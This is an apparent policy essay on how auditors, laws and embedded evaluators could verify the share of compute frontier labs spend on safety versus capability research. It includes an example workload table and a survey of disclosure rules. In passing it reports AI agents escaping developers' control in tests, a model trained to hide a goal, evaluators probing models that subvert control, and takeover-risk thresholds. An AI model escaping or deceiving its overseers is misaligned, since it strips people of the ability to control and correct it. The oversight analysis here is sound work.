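Two months later, Amodei cited safety in support of the opposite decision, arguing that the money from Anthropic's listing strengthened the company's resolve. Both men could be right about their own companies, since a lab with huge contracts to pay may need cash to survive a pause, while a lab that already has the cash may be freer without public shareholders. But both used safety to defend decisions that their companies already had good financial reasons to make.

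## How an auditor could check what computing was used for

OpenAI has published no figures that would show whether it is keeping its promise of compute for safety, and Anthropic's 6% share is based on its own sorting. To test these claims, an outsider needs a record of what the chips did. In a November 2026 piece for the AI Futures Project, Larsen and Dean proposed "verified compute allocation disclosures", in which a lab would log all its computing, sort it into categories and publish the shares, and an independent auditor would check the result. They mainly want labs to be able to prove that they have slowed down, but the same records could be used to answer much of the attribution question.

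### From a log to a published share

The lab starts by building a database of every job that runs on its chips, with each job measured in GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour). The four types of job are research and development, inference for customers, inference for the lab's own use, and monitoring. Each entry records who ran the job, when, and on what kind of chip. A research entry also includes the code and datasets, while an inference entry includes the model and the amount of text it processed. The lab also keeps transcripts, except where it has agreed not to store a customer's data.

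Entries also link to one another. If an AI agent starts an experiment, the log records the agent and any further jobs the experiment started. Inference entries record whether the output is later used in training. An auditor can therefore trace a piece of work from the person or agent that started it to the model that benefited. This record is more useful than a job title such as "robustness study".

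Next, the lab converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100 equivalents. This is difficult because, as *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* explains, the work a chip does depends on the software and on the network that links it to other chips. The same chip can therefore deliver very different amounts of computing in two data centres. Larsen and Dean want labs to publish their conversion ratios, so that readers can at least redo the sums with different ones.

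The lab then sorts the jobs, using both AI and human reviewers. Any job with "any positive capabilities effects" counts as capability work, even if it also makes models safer. That includes training more capable models, running experiments to improve algorithms or data, producing and filtering training data, and the lab's own use of AI for any of these. Customer traffic that the lab later trains on also counts. In Larsen and Dean's example breakdown, including this traffic raises the capability share of all compute from 64% to 66%.

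This rule is stricter than Anthropic's, which counts work as capability work when it helps safety and capability equally. A project that mostly helps safety but also makes the model slightly better at coding would presumably count as safety work at Anthropic and as capability work under Larsen and Dean's rule. They admit that their definition has many edge cases, but they don't think the exact line matters much as long as a lab can't get large capability gains from compute it has classified as safety.

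That is reasonable if the aim is to verify a slowdown, but it makes the published shares a poor measure of safety work. Some safety research is counted as capability work, while the category for other research can include work unrelated to safety, such as a study of how customers use the product. A strict rule can also discourage good behavior. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for counting the compute used to develop a model, and warns against counting it in a way that discourages responsible risk management. If a safety project with a small useful side effect counts against a lab's limited allowance for capability work, the lab has a reason to drop the project.

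Finally, the lab publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimate of the error, and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it classed as non-capability work. A project's chance of selection in each draw is proportional to its compute, so one that used 10% of the compute in this category would have about a 96% chance of appearing in 30 independent draws. The sample could easily miss a small project, but mislabelling a small project would change the total less.

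### One month's log

The hypothetical lab below has H100s and a newer chip that does 2.5 times as much work per hour. The figures are in millions of chip-hours for one month.

| Job | Chip | Chip-hours | H100-equivalent hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the next model | Newer | 20 | 50 |
| Experiments on training methods | H100 | 10 | 10 |
| Answering customers | Newer | 8 | 20 |
| Misuse filters | H100 | 4 | 4 |
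| Tests for deception | H100 | 3 | 3 |
| Training against flattery | Newer | 2 | 5 |
| Idle | H100 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | | 55 | 100 |

Most of these are easy to classify. The difficult one is the training against flattery. The safety team ran it to stop the model from telling users what they want to hear, but the model also became better at finding bugs, because it no longer praises broken code. The lab can count the job in at least three ways:

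| How the lab counts the flattery job | Safety research as a share of all compute | Safety research as a share of research compute |
|---|---|---|
| As capability work | 3% | 4.4% |
| Half as each | 5.5% | 8.1% |
| As safety work | 8% | 11.8% |

Larsen and Dean's rule gives the top row. A lab that classified the job by the team's purpose would report the bottom row, where the safety share is more than two and a half times as high for the same work. The capability share changes much less in proportion, from 65% to 60%. The choice of rule has the largest proportional effect on the smaller category, which at today's labs is safety.

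The weighting of chips also affects the result. The deception tests ran on old chips, so they account for 5.5% of the raw chip-hours but only 3% of the computing. If an auditor counted the newer chip as only 2 H100s, the tests' share of the computing would be 3.5%. A dispute about the conversion ratio would therefore change the result by half a percentage point here, compared with five points for a dispute about one job.

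An auditor could settle some of the second dispute by checking how the lab later used the flattery training. If the lab used it in its next commercial model and advertised the improvement in coding, there would be a public record of the capability benefit. The team's original purpose would still be hard to establish, but the auditor wouldn't need to know it to apply a rule based on effects.

### What a 6% error would allow

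Larsen and Dean don't think the basic method is good enough for verifying a slowdown. A lab that had promised to cut capability research would be under heavy pressure to make its figures look better than they were. They argue that additional auditing measures could still limit the error to about 6%.

The 6% is their own estimate of how well those measures would work, and no frontier lab seems to have tested it by completing such an audit. They also say they published quickly because of the urgency and aren't very confident in any one detail. The figure is best read as a target for a system that hasn't been built yet.

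If the error is 6 percentage points of a lab's total compute, a reported capability share of 66% means a true share between 60% and 72%, and a reported share of 20% means one between 14% and 26%. These ranges are far enough apart for an auditor to confirm the large cut that Larsen and Dean have in mind, or to catch a lab that lied about making it. But their example lab uses only 4% of its compute for research that doesn't advance capability. With the same error, the true figure could be anything from zero to 10%, so the auditor might not be able to tell whether the lab had doubled its safety research.

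Checking what computing was used for is difficult partly because the lab writes the log. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) divides the auditor's task into confirming that the lab used the visible compute as it claims and confirming that there is no other compute. Even a perfect answer to one is of little use without the other. Executives could deceive the auditor, and staff could deceive the executives. Even if nobody lies, people who know that their work will be judged by its category may come to describe it in terms that suit them.

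Larsen and Dean would discourage false reports by moving the figures into documents for which a company is legally liable, such as its financial disclosures. They expect chief executives and boards would then check the numbers carefully themselves. This seems right, and it would help most with careless errors and less with honest disagreement about what a project was for.

Suppliers can provide a separate check on the total. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes audits in which a cloud provider compiles its allocation logs, bills and usage records to show how many operations it supplied to each customer. The proposal is meant for enforcing export controls, but it suits labs that rent their chips. It wouldn't work as well for Google or Meta. The auditor would need records from every supplier. If they billed a lab for 100 million chip-hours and the lab's log accounts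 for 90 million, she knows that 10 million are missing.

Nobody could read every entry in a log of this size. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors start with the jobs that use the most compute and check whether those are capability research. In the example above, the four largest jobs use 85% of the lab's computing, so checking them would be an efficient way to enforce a limit on capability work. To measure safety research, an auditor would also have to check the small jobs, where most of it would be.

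### What outside measurements can detect

Researchers had worked on ways to verify AI training for several years before Larsen and Dean's proposal. Many were thinking about treaties between countries that don't trust each other, so they wanted evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's own description of its work.

The amount of compute is the easiest thing to check. Large AI projects are hard to hide because they need thousands of chips in one place and a great deal of electricity. Lawfare also points out that it is simple to state how many operations a chip can perform per second. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things inspectors can verify now or will be able to soon. "Allocation" could mean several things here, and establishing which company used a cluster does not establish why the company used it.

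Shavit's 2023 proposal went further and covered the training run itself. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep enough information to show an inspector how the training had produced that snapshot. According to Gan's summary, this kind of monitoring can verify compliance with rules on large training runs. An inspector could learn that a model took more operations to train than the law allows, or that the developer trained it on forbidden data. Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that cloud providers can also tell whether a customer's job is training or inference without knowing what the model is for.

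More recently, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) looked for the same distinction in the current that a GPU draws. Kimpson measured the current with a coil that needs no cooperation from the chip's operator. He recorded 23.4 hours of idling, inference and training, then fitted a statistical model to only the idling and inference, which counted as permitted work. The model was meant to flag anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows in which the GPU was doing prohibited training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways.

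The method depends on a complete record of permitted work. When Kimpson left idling out of the record, the monitor raised an alarm for 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle. He considers this a relatively safe way to fail, because the operator and inspector would notice it immediately. A test on one GPU is still far from showing that the method would work in a data centre where thousands of chips switch between jobs.

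Power readings are less useful for ruling out undeclared work altogether. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) calculates how much covert computing is consistent with a given power reading. An inspector who reads the power and checks only the number format of the declared work gets a loose limit. To tighten it, she needs enough access to re-run some of the declared jobs, or good grounds for assuming something about the covert work.

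Another approach is to record the data that passes into and out of a cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents these records as raw evidence that inspectors could later use to check whether a developer used its compute as declared. The method is not meant to find undeclared clusters.

| Method | Amount of compute | Kind of work | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
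| Suppliers' bills and allocation logs | Yes | Not from the totals alone | No |
| Shavit's chip snapshots | For large training runs | Yes, with details of the training | No |
| Cloud providers' observations | Yes | Training or inference | No |
| Kimpson's current sensor | No | Permitted work or something else | No |
| Recorded cluster traffic | In part | Yes, after further checks | No |
| Larsen and Dean's audited log | Yes | Yes | In part, from code, data and later use |

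The last column is mostly empty because chip and power readings don't distinguish safety experiments like Hubinger's from ordinary training. In that experiment, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to hide a goal and then tried to train the deception away. An inspector with Kimpson's sensor could enforce a ban on all training, but the ban would stop Hubinger's experiment as well as the training of commercial models.

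Technical checks are therefore most useful for making a lab's log harder to falsify. If a lab reports that half its chips were serving customers, an auditor can test that without reading any customer's messages. But to test a claim that a training run was for safety, she has to read the code and results and make a judgment, and she may see a lot of confidential material. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for US regulation, suggests that AI systems could do some of this reading, since people can shut an AI auditor down and wipe its memory afterwards.

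### Minimum shares and caps

Once an auditor can check how a lab divides its compute, a regulator could require a particular division. The AI Futures Project proposes that labs use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose results they publish, leaving at most 5% for capability research. It modelled these limits as starting when AI can fully automate software engineering, meaning that a company would rather fire all its human programmers than give up AI. The project members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. Until then, they would like the government and labs to try a safety minimum of 5–20%.

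Other proposals use different figures. Lifland gives a 10% cap on AI research and development as an example. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap on capability work from January 2027 would delay rapid AI self-improvement by about a year. They think this most likely wouldn't be enough to prevent AI from taking control, and would use the year to put a more durable policy in place. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

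The table applies these figures to the $8.95 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Bengio and colleagues wrote about whole budgets, so their row is only a rough comparison.

| Rule | Amount for the half-year |
|---|---|
| Safety gets at least 25% of all compute | $2.24 billion |
| Safety gets at least a third of research compute | $1.98 billion |
| *Estimated safety compute at Anthropic* | *$0.36 billion* |
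| Capability work gets at most 15% of all compute | $1.34 billion |
| Capability work gets at most 10% | $0.90 billion |
| Capability work gets at most 5% | $0.45 billion |
| *Anthropic's other research and internal use* | *$5.57 billion* |

The two safety minimums come to similar amounts, each about six times the estimate of what Anthropic used. The caps would be a much bigger change. Even the mildest would cut the amount in the last row by three-quarters, although some of the $5.57 billion is ordinary company work that might not count as capability research.

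A lab that has to use at least 25% of its compute for safety will want to call as much of its work as possible "safety". The AI Futures Project thinks regulators would find it very hard to decide which research counts, because labs know more about their own research and most of it will mix safety with other aims. It would therefore have auditors check whether the lab publishes its code and results, rather than judge what the work was for. The project credits the idea to Hubinger.

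A lab might be able to spend $10 million of compute to find a training trick that would be worth $30 million if kept secret. If the lab used its safety compute and had to publish the trick, rivals could use it too, and the advantage might be worth only $5 million, so the lab would lose money. It could still use that compute for capability research, but it would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with everyone else.

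This is probably the cleverest part of the proposal, but it doesn't remove the overlap between safety and capability research. A lab may openly use 5% of its compute for capability research, and the project assumes in its own model that the safety research would advance capability as much as another 5% would. Publication can also make the safety work worse, because a lab that doesn't want to expose its newest methods may run its safety experiments on older code, and the results may not apply to the models that matter. The project would let labs withhold some code, such as anything that reveals a model's architecture, and ask auditors for further exceptions, but each exception restores some of the secrecy that the rule was meant to remove.

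A 25% quota could also waste computing, because labs will run experiments just to fill it, and people may already struggle to check all the safety research that AI agents can produce. The AI Futures Project would start at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if labs used all of it for capability research, and raise the figure once the rule seemed to be producing safety progress. But 5% of Anthropic's bill is $0.45 billion, not far above what it may already be using, so a floor that low would mostly affect what the lab has to publish.

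Chips that a lab takes from capability research could be wasted too. Anthropic has said that customers want more compute than it has, so it could presumably sell much of the freed capacity. But Gan notes that Anthropic also warned investors that if its needs changed, it might be left with infrastructure poorly suited to them. Clusters built for training might be an example.

The numbers are hard to defend. The AI Futures Project spent "the better part of a week" on its proposals and offers 70% and 25% as examples. It didn't derive the 25% from a list of safety projects and their costs, so there is no more reason to think that share is sufficient than there was for OpenAI's 20%. The project also acknowledges that a constant share gains most of the extra time while AI is still relatively weak, when the time is less valuable.

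The project would eventually prefer a limit on risk, such as a 1% chance per month that AI irreversibly takes control, set by outside assessors with access to each lab. A risk limit is closer to what people care about, but it depends on the assessors' judgment, and labs would press them to find everything safe. A government hostile to a company could also use the assessments to punish it. Compute shares are a crude measure of danger, but an auditor can count them, and the same percentage applies to every lab. IFP, a US think tank, suggests a compromise in which research on automating AI development continues until it crosses a risk threshold. Labs would then get incentives to move compute and staff to uses such as serving customers.

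Another weakness of a percentage cap is that the allowance grows with the lab's fleet. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, so after 18 months the fleet is eight times as large, and 5% of it can do as much capability research as 40% of the original fleet could. A lab that wants 15 units of compute for capability research under a 15% cap needs a fleet of 100 units and a use for the other 85. The cap could encourage the lab to order more chips, and the lab could truthfully tell investors that it needed them because of a safety rule.

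A limit on the absolute amount would avoid this. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on the total compute that a company uses for internal research and development. If regulators set the cap as a fixed number of operations, ordering more chips wouldn't raise it. The auditor would also only have to separate research from serving customers, which is far easier than separating safety research from capability research. The drawback is that safety and capability research would compete for compute under the same cap, and the record of OpenAI's Superalignment team suggests that safety research would lose.

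### Compute for outside researchers

A lab can avoid many of these disputes by giving some of its compute away. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, compute donated to outside AI safety nonprofits would count towards the safety minimum. The auditor could confirm how much the lab donated and who received it, without classifying thousands of internal jobs.

Donating chips to another organization would also be a better signal, because a growth lab couldn't use them for product work and call it safety research. But a careful lab would no longer be able to choose the experiments, so it may reasonably prefer to keep the work in-house.

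Even one percent of Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026, about $90 million, would be a lot for a nonprofit. Chips alone would be enough for researchers who work on openly released models, but those who study frontier models also need access to those models, which a lab may guard more closely than its chips.

Researchers who depend on a lab for compute may also hesitate to publish results that embarrass it, especially if it can end the arrangement at any time. The lab could reduce this problem by committing the compute for several years and letting an independent body choose the projects. It would then be funding research that might count against it, which a company interested only in growth would have little reason to do.

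## What laws and outside reviewers can require labs to show

An auditor can check a lab's workload log only if the lab shares it. Several laws already require frontier labs to disclose information about their finances, their aims or the dangers of their models, and since September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI have also begun giving outside reviewers access. None of the laws seems to require a lab to publish how it divides its compute, although a European code mentions computing resources.

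### Selling shares

Under Item 504 of the disclosure rules, which LegalFix's *§ 229.504* reproduces, a company that sells shares to the US public must state the principal purposes for which it will use the money and "the approximate amount intended to be used for each such purpose". If a lab planned to spend $5 billion of the proceeds on safety research and considered that a principal purpose, it would have to tell investors the approximate figure.

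The rule also lets a company avoid giving a detailed spending plan. "Details of proposed expenditures need not be given," and a company with "no current specific plan" can say so and discuss its main reasons for the offering instead. Cooley's *Use of Proceeds*, a drafting guide for S-1s, uses a company with no specific plan as its model. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), a company may reserve the right to change its plans if it explains what might lead it to do so and what the alternatives are.

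Suppose a lab raises $80 billion and lists $60 billion for computing capacity and $20 billion for general corporate purposes. Either amount could include safety research. The description would be equally accurate if safety got $10 billion or nothing, so it doesn't help determine how much of the raise is for safety. Olshan, another law firm, observes that many companies routinely give little detail, perhaps because they don't want to reveal their plans to competitors.

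Companies must be more specific once they have the money. Later reports must state what a company actually spent, and "merely earmarking funds" doesn't count, according to guidance from staff at the SEC (2008), the US securities regulator. The staff add that this duty starts with the first periodic report after the offering's registration takes effect, which for Anthropic is probably its annual report for 2026.

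Even so, these reports are unlikely to separate spending on safety from spending on growth, because a payment to a cloud provider can cover both. Money is also interchangeable. Anthropic had $131.8 billion before the offering, so it could pay Google from the new money and its safety researchers from the old, or the reverse, without changing what it spent on either.

Nobody checks these statements the way an auditor would check a log. SEC staff review a prospectus before the sale, and an accounting firm audits the financial statements, but the cover of Anthropic's S-1 carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". The main discipline is that investors can later sue if a registration statement misstates a material fact, meaning a fact that would matter to a reasonable investor. They don't have to prove that the company intended to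 deceive them.

In March 2024 the SEC settled charges against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false claims about their use of AI (SEC, 2024). Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, said they had told clients they "were using AI in certain ways when, in fact, they were not". The firms paid a combined $400,000 in penalties. The amounts were small, but the cases show that claims are risky when investigators can check them, as they could here by finding out what software the firms ran.

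A lab that told investors "we use a fifth of our compute for safety" would be taking a similar risk, at least if it defined safety. "We need this compute for safety" is much harder to disprove because it is a claim about reasons, so the law gives a lab's lawyers a strong incentive to prefer the vaguer sentence. The law would still make a precise figure more credible if a lab chose to include one, which is why Larsen and Dean want compute shares in financial disclosures.

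### Balancing profit against a public benefit

OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Anthropic told investors that it must balance "the pecuniary interests of our stockholders" with the interests of people its conduct affects and with its stated public benefit, the responsible development of advanced AI. This duty doesn't specify how much compute should go to safety, so a board could claim to have balanced these aims whether it gave safety 1% of the compute or 30%.

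Delaware also requires the company to report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. The board chooses the standards for measuring progress, and unless the company's charter says otherwise, the company doesn't have to publish the report or have an outsider verify it. A lab's board could choose to measure progress by safety's share of compute or by the number of safety papers the lab published.

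Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, so someone who is endangered by a model but owns no shares can't. In a listed company, they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, that was about 24,100 shares, which an ordinary investment fund could easily buy. But the law protects directors who make an informed decision without a personal interest in it, unless no person of sound judgment would approve the decision. A court would therefore tell a board that it had given safety too few chips only in an extreme case.

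Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to make the duty more than a formality. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and generally elect a majority of the board. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* describes a board of seven. The trust elects three directors, and shareholders elect another three, with the founders holding just over half the votes. The trust nominates the seventh, subject to the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control.

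The trust therefore has less independent power than "a majority of the board" suggests. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. He considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told HeadTopics that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

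Unlike the others in this section, directors can ask management for the full breakdown of compute, including any safety team requests that management refused, and can vote to change the allocation. But they don't have to tell the public what they find.

### What two attorneys general can ask of OpenAI

OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, answers to the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it operates. Both allowed the company to restructure in October 2025 on conditions. The Foundation keeps the power to appoint and remove the for-profit's directors. Those directors must consider the mission and set aside shareholders' financial interests when deciding questions of safety and security. A Foundation committee oversees safety and can stop a model's release.

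This is stricter than the ordinary duty to balance, and public officials can enforce it. If the directors treated the division of compute as a safety question, they would have to decide it without regard to profit. But the published conditions mostly cover who makes decisions and what they may consider. They don't set a share of compute for safety or require OpenAI to publish one.

California has since sued OpenAI on other grounds. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the suit on 16 November 2026 against both the Foundation and the for-profit company over the Hugging Face attack, under laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports his claim that OpenAI's promises about safety and security are deceptive. A company spokesman replied that the suit singles out OpenAI over a challenge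 every major lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

The case already gives some idea of how much a legal investigation can add to voluntary disclosure. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases of agents getting out of its control in tests, but had made only 27 public. The two sides may define an incident differently, but if the state's count is right, the public had heard about no more than a third of the cases.

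The penalties could be trivial. At $2,500 per violation for each defendant, the two defendants would pay a total of $400,000 if a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each. Bonta's requests for court orders and the surrender of profits matter far more.

Lawsuits are also one of the few ways outsiders can learn why a lab wanted money. Musk's case made public Greg Brockman's diary, including its line about reaching $1 billion. If OpenAI's planning documents showed how much compute it would have ordered without a safety programme, they would be much better evidence than any published percentage. But a court would have to consider them relevant, and it might not in a case about escaped agents.

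### AI laws in Europe and the states

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to addressing compute for safety. Its safety and security chapter requires company leaders to oversee the resources given to the people who manage severe risks from a model, including staff, money, access to information and "computational resources". These resources must be appropriate to the risks, but the code doesn't specify an amount.

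The European Commission's AI Office checks compliance and receives companies' safety frameworks and model reports, while the public may get only summaries. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

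An official could use the code to ask how much compute a lab's risk staff had requested and how much they got. That would be the closest current law comes to asking whether safety work gets enough compute. The answer might cover only part of the lab's safety work, because the staff who manage risks from a particular model may not be responsible for long-term alignment research. The official might also have no reason to publish the answer.

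California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. The law also forbids a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A lab might therefore break the law by falsely claiming to have reserved a tenth of its compute for controlling dangerous models, but it would not break the law by publishing no figure.

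SB 53 doesn't require an independent audit. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required one, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Legislators returned to the idea in 2026, and Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. The scope of such an audit depends on the standard the auditor uses. If that standard is the lab's own published framework, the lab can keep compute out of the audit by leaving it out of the framework.

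New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety measures and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. These requirements concern the dangers of AI, so a lab could meet them without disclosing how many chips its safety researchers use.

Federal proposals have much the same emphasis. Fist, Khan and colleagues summarize the FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 bill, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. Under the bill, developers would send the Department of Commerce confidential assessments of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, and would report critical incidents within 72 hours. Officials would learn more about research inside the labs, but not necessarily how the labs divide their compute.

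Fist and colleagues, whose recommendations come mostly from the Institute for Progress, want more transparency about five subjects: the general science of AI progress, AI's ability to automate research tasks, each company's progress towards automating its research, its risk management and incidents, and the rules it trains its models to follow. A breakdown of compute would fit best under company progress, but they would leave that subject to voluntary disclosure. They would limit legal mandates mainly to risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the rules for models. Even under this fairly ambitious plan, a lab would not have to disclose how it divides its compute.

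### Reviewers inside the labs

Embedded evaluators could learn much more than these laws require labs to publish. They are outside reviewers who work inside a lab with access similar to that of its own risk staff. Amodei offered such access in his September essay, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. The two companies have since set up quite different arrangements.

Anthropic gave METR access in October. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware and office space, and can use roughly the same internal systems as the company's risk teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or its practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly challenge a redaction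 without revealing what it covers.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside reviewers. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing one chapter of a risk report. Reviewers in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR has the broadest access.

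Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives "compute or training information" as an example of what the company considers too commercially sensitive to publish. It presents evaluators as the solution because they can see the sensitive material and tell the public what they conclude. This access, together with Anthropic's plan to let evaluators monitor its pace measurements, makes METR the outsider best placed to check the 6% safety share.

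METR's first report under the new arrangement covered a different subject, how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but it shows how much evidence can be redacted before publication. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions about risk freely, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it lists which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know where they have to trust METR's reasoning, which is much of the report's argument.

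OpenAI announced its own programme with four organizations a month later. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. None of these assignments covers how OpenAI divides its compute.

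In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz praises OpenAI's choice of partners but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the organizations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such reviews exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

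Those conversations matter for questions about compute, because an assessor with only model checkpoints and source code could miss that a lab had refused its safety team's requests. The fullest account of what happened to OpenAI's 20% pledge came from half a dozen people who knew what the Superalignment team had asked for and been refused.

Staff may also be afraid to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this.

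AI companies signed the voluntary White House accord at the end of September, agreeing to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted by CNBC. The accord adds little detail to this promise. OpenAI describes its part as independent assessment of its "safety controls", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company could meet that description without showing the auditor any figures about compute.

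### Secrecy, payment and cost

Labs have a fair case for keeping some of this information secret. A full workload log would show rivals which methods a lab is betting on, and Anthropic said its redactions of METR's report removed information that could speed up other developers. Fist and colleagues consider the problem manageable because they think the leading American and Chinese labs probably already understand most of the industry-wide technical measures, and that the public interest in how individual companies automate research outweighs commercial sensitivity.

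The objection is weakest for broad shares. Anthropic published its safety share in September, so it evidently doesn't consider that number too sensitive to release. A lab could let an evaluator see every job and publish only a few totals. Competitors would learn little from these totals, although they might still infer from a monthly capability share when a large training run had begun.

Financial ties between labs and reviewers are a more serious problem. Anthropic will fund a review by Accenture, a consulting firm it already runs a joint business group with. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this with an open letter in which evaluators argued that embedded reviewers shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. OpenAI's choice of Goodfire raises a similar concern. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered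 buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

Companies pay their financial auditors too, so payment alone doesn't make a review worthless. But US law limits what else those auditors may sell to the same client, and a public board inspects their work. AI evaluators face no equivalent limits or inspections, and the lab can choose a different evaluator next year. Nonprofits that fund their own evaluations avoid part of this conflict of interest, though they still depend on the lab for access.

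Cost is a weak objection to hiring outside reviewers. Six reviewers paid $500,000 a year would cost $3 million, and 100 would cost $50 million, or about 0.3% of Anthropic's annual compute bill at the early 2026 rate. A shortage of qualified people is the more likely obstacle. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier lab because they will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. His criticism would apply especially to a compute audit, since safety work is mostly in the small jobs that a busy team would leave until last.

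There is also a good argument against requiring labs to publish safety spending at all. A lab can spend less on a safeguard without neglecting safety, as Anthropic's cheaper filters showed. A large total can also make a lab's safety effort look greater than it is. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide. For each company, that minimum is $200 million a year, less than a third of what Anthropic's safety compute alone would cost at the estimated rate. If existing spending counts, Anthropic could reach its $1 billion without doing anything new.

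This is a reason not to grade labs by the share of compute they spend on safety. An outsider who wants to know whether a model is safe should look at incidents, test results and the strength of safeguards, and most of the AI laws sensibly start there. But a lab that cites safety when it asks for money is making a claim about resources. Checking that claim requires seeing where the compute went, which a clean incident record doesn't show.

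| Instrument | What the lab must show | Who checks | Does it reach the division of compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share-sale rules | Main uses of the money, then actual spending | SEC staff, and investors who sue | Only if the lab chooses to be specific |
| Public benefit corporation law | A report to shareholders every two years | The board, and shareholders with a large enough stake | Only if the board picks it as a standard |
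| Anthropic's trust | Nothing to the public | Directors it elects | Yes, internally, if directors ask |
| Conditions on OpenAI's restructuring | Mainly matters of governance | Attorneys general of Delaware and California | No set share; officials could ask |
| EU Code of Practice | How the lab manages severe risks, including resources | The EU's AI Office | In part, for risk staff, without a minimum |
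| California's SB 53 | A risk framework and serious incidents | State officials | No, though false claims may be illegal |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Compliance, through annual audits from 2028 | An auditor | Probably only if the lab's framework covers it |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety measures and serious incidents | A state office and the attorney general | No |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Internal evidence about risks, with redactions | METR, and others with less access | Possibly, but Anthropic may redact it |
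| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Evidence for specific alignment and monitoring questions | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | Not in the first assignments |
| White House accord | Safety controls, by OpenAI's description | An auditor or evaluator the lab chooses | Not by its terms |
| Institute for Progress proposals | Research automation voluntarily, risk management by law | The public and the government | Only voluntarily |
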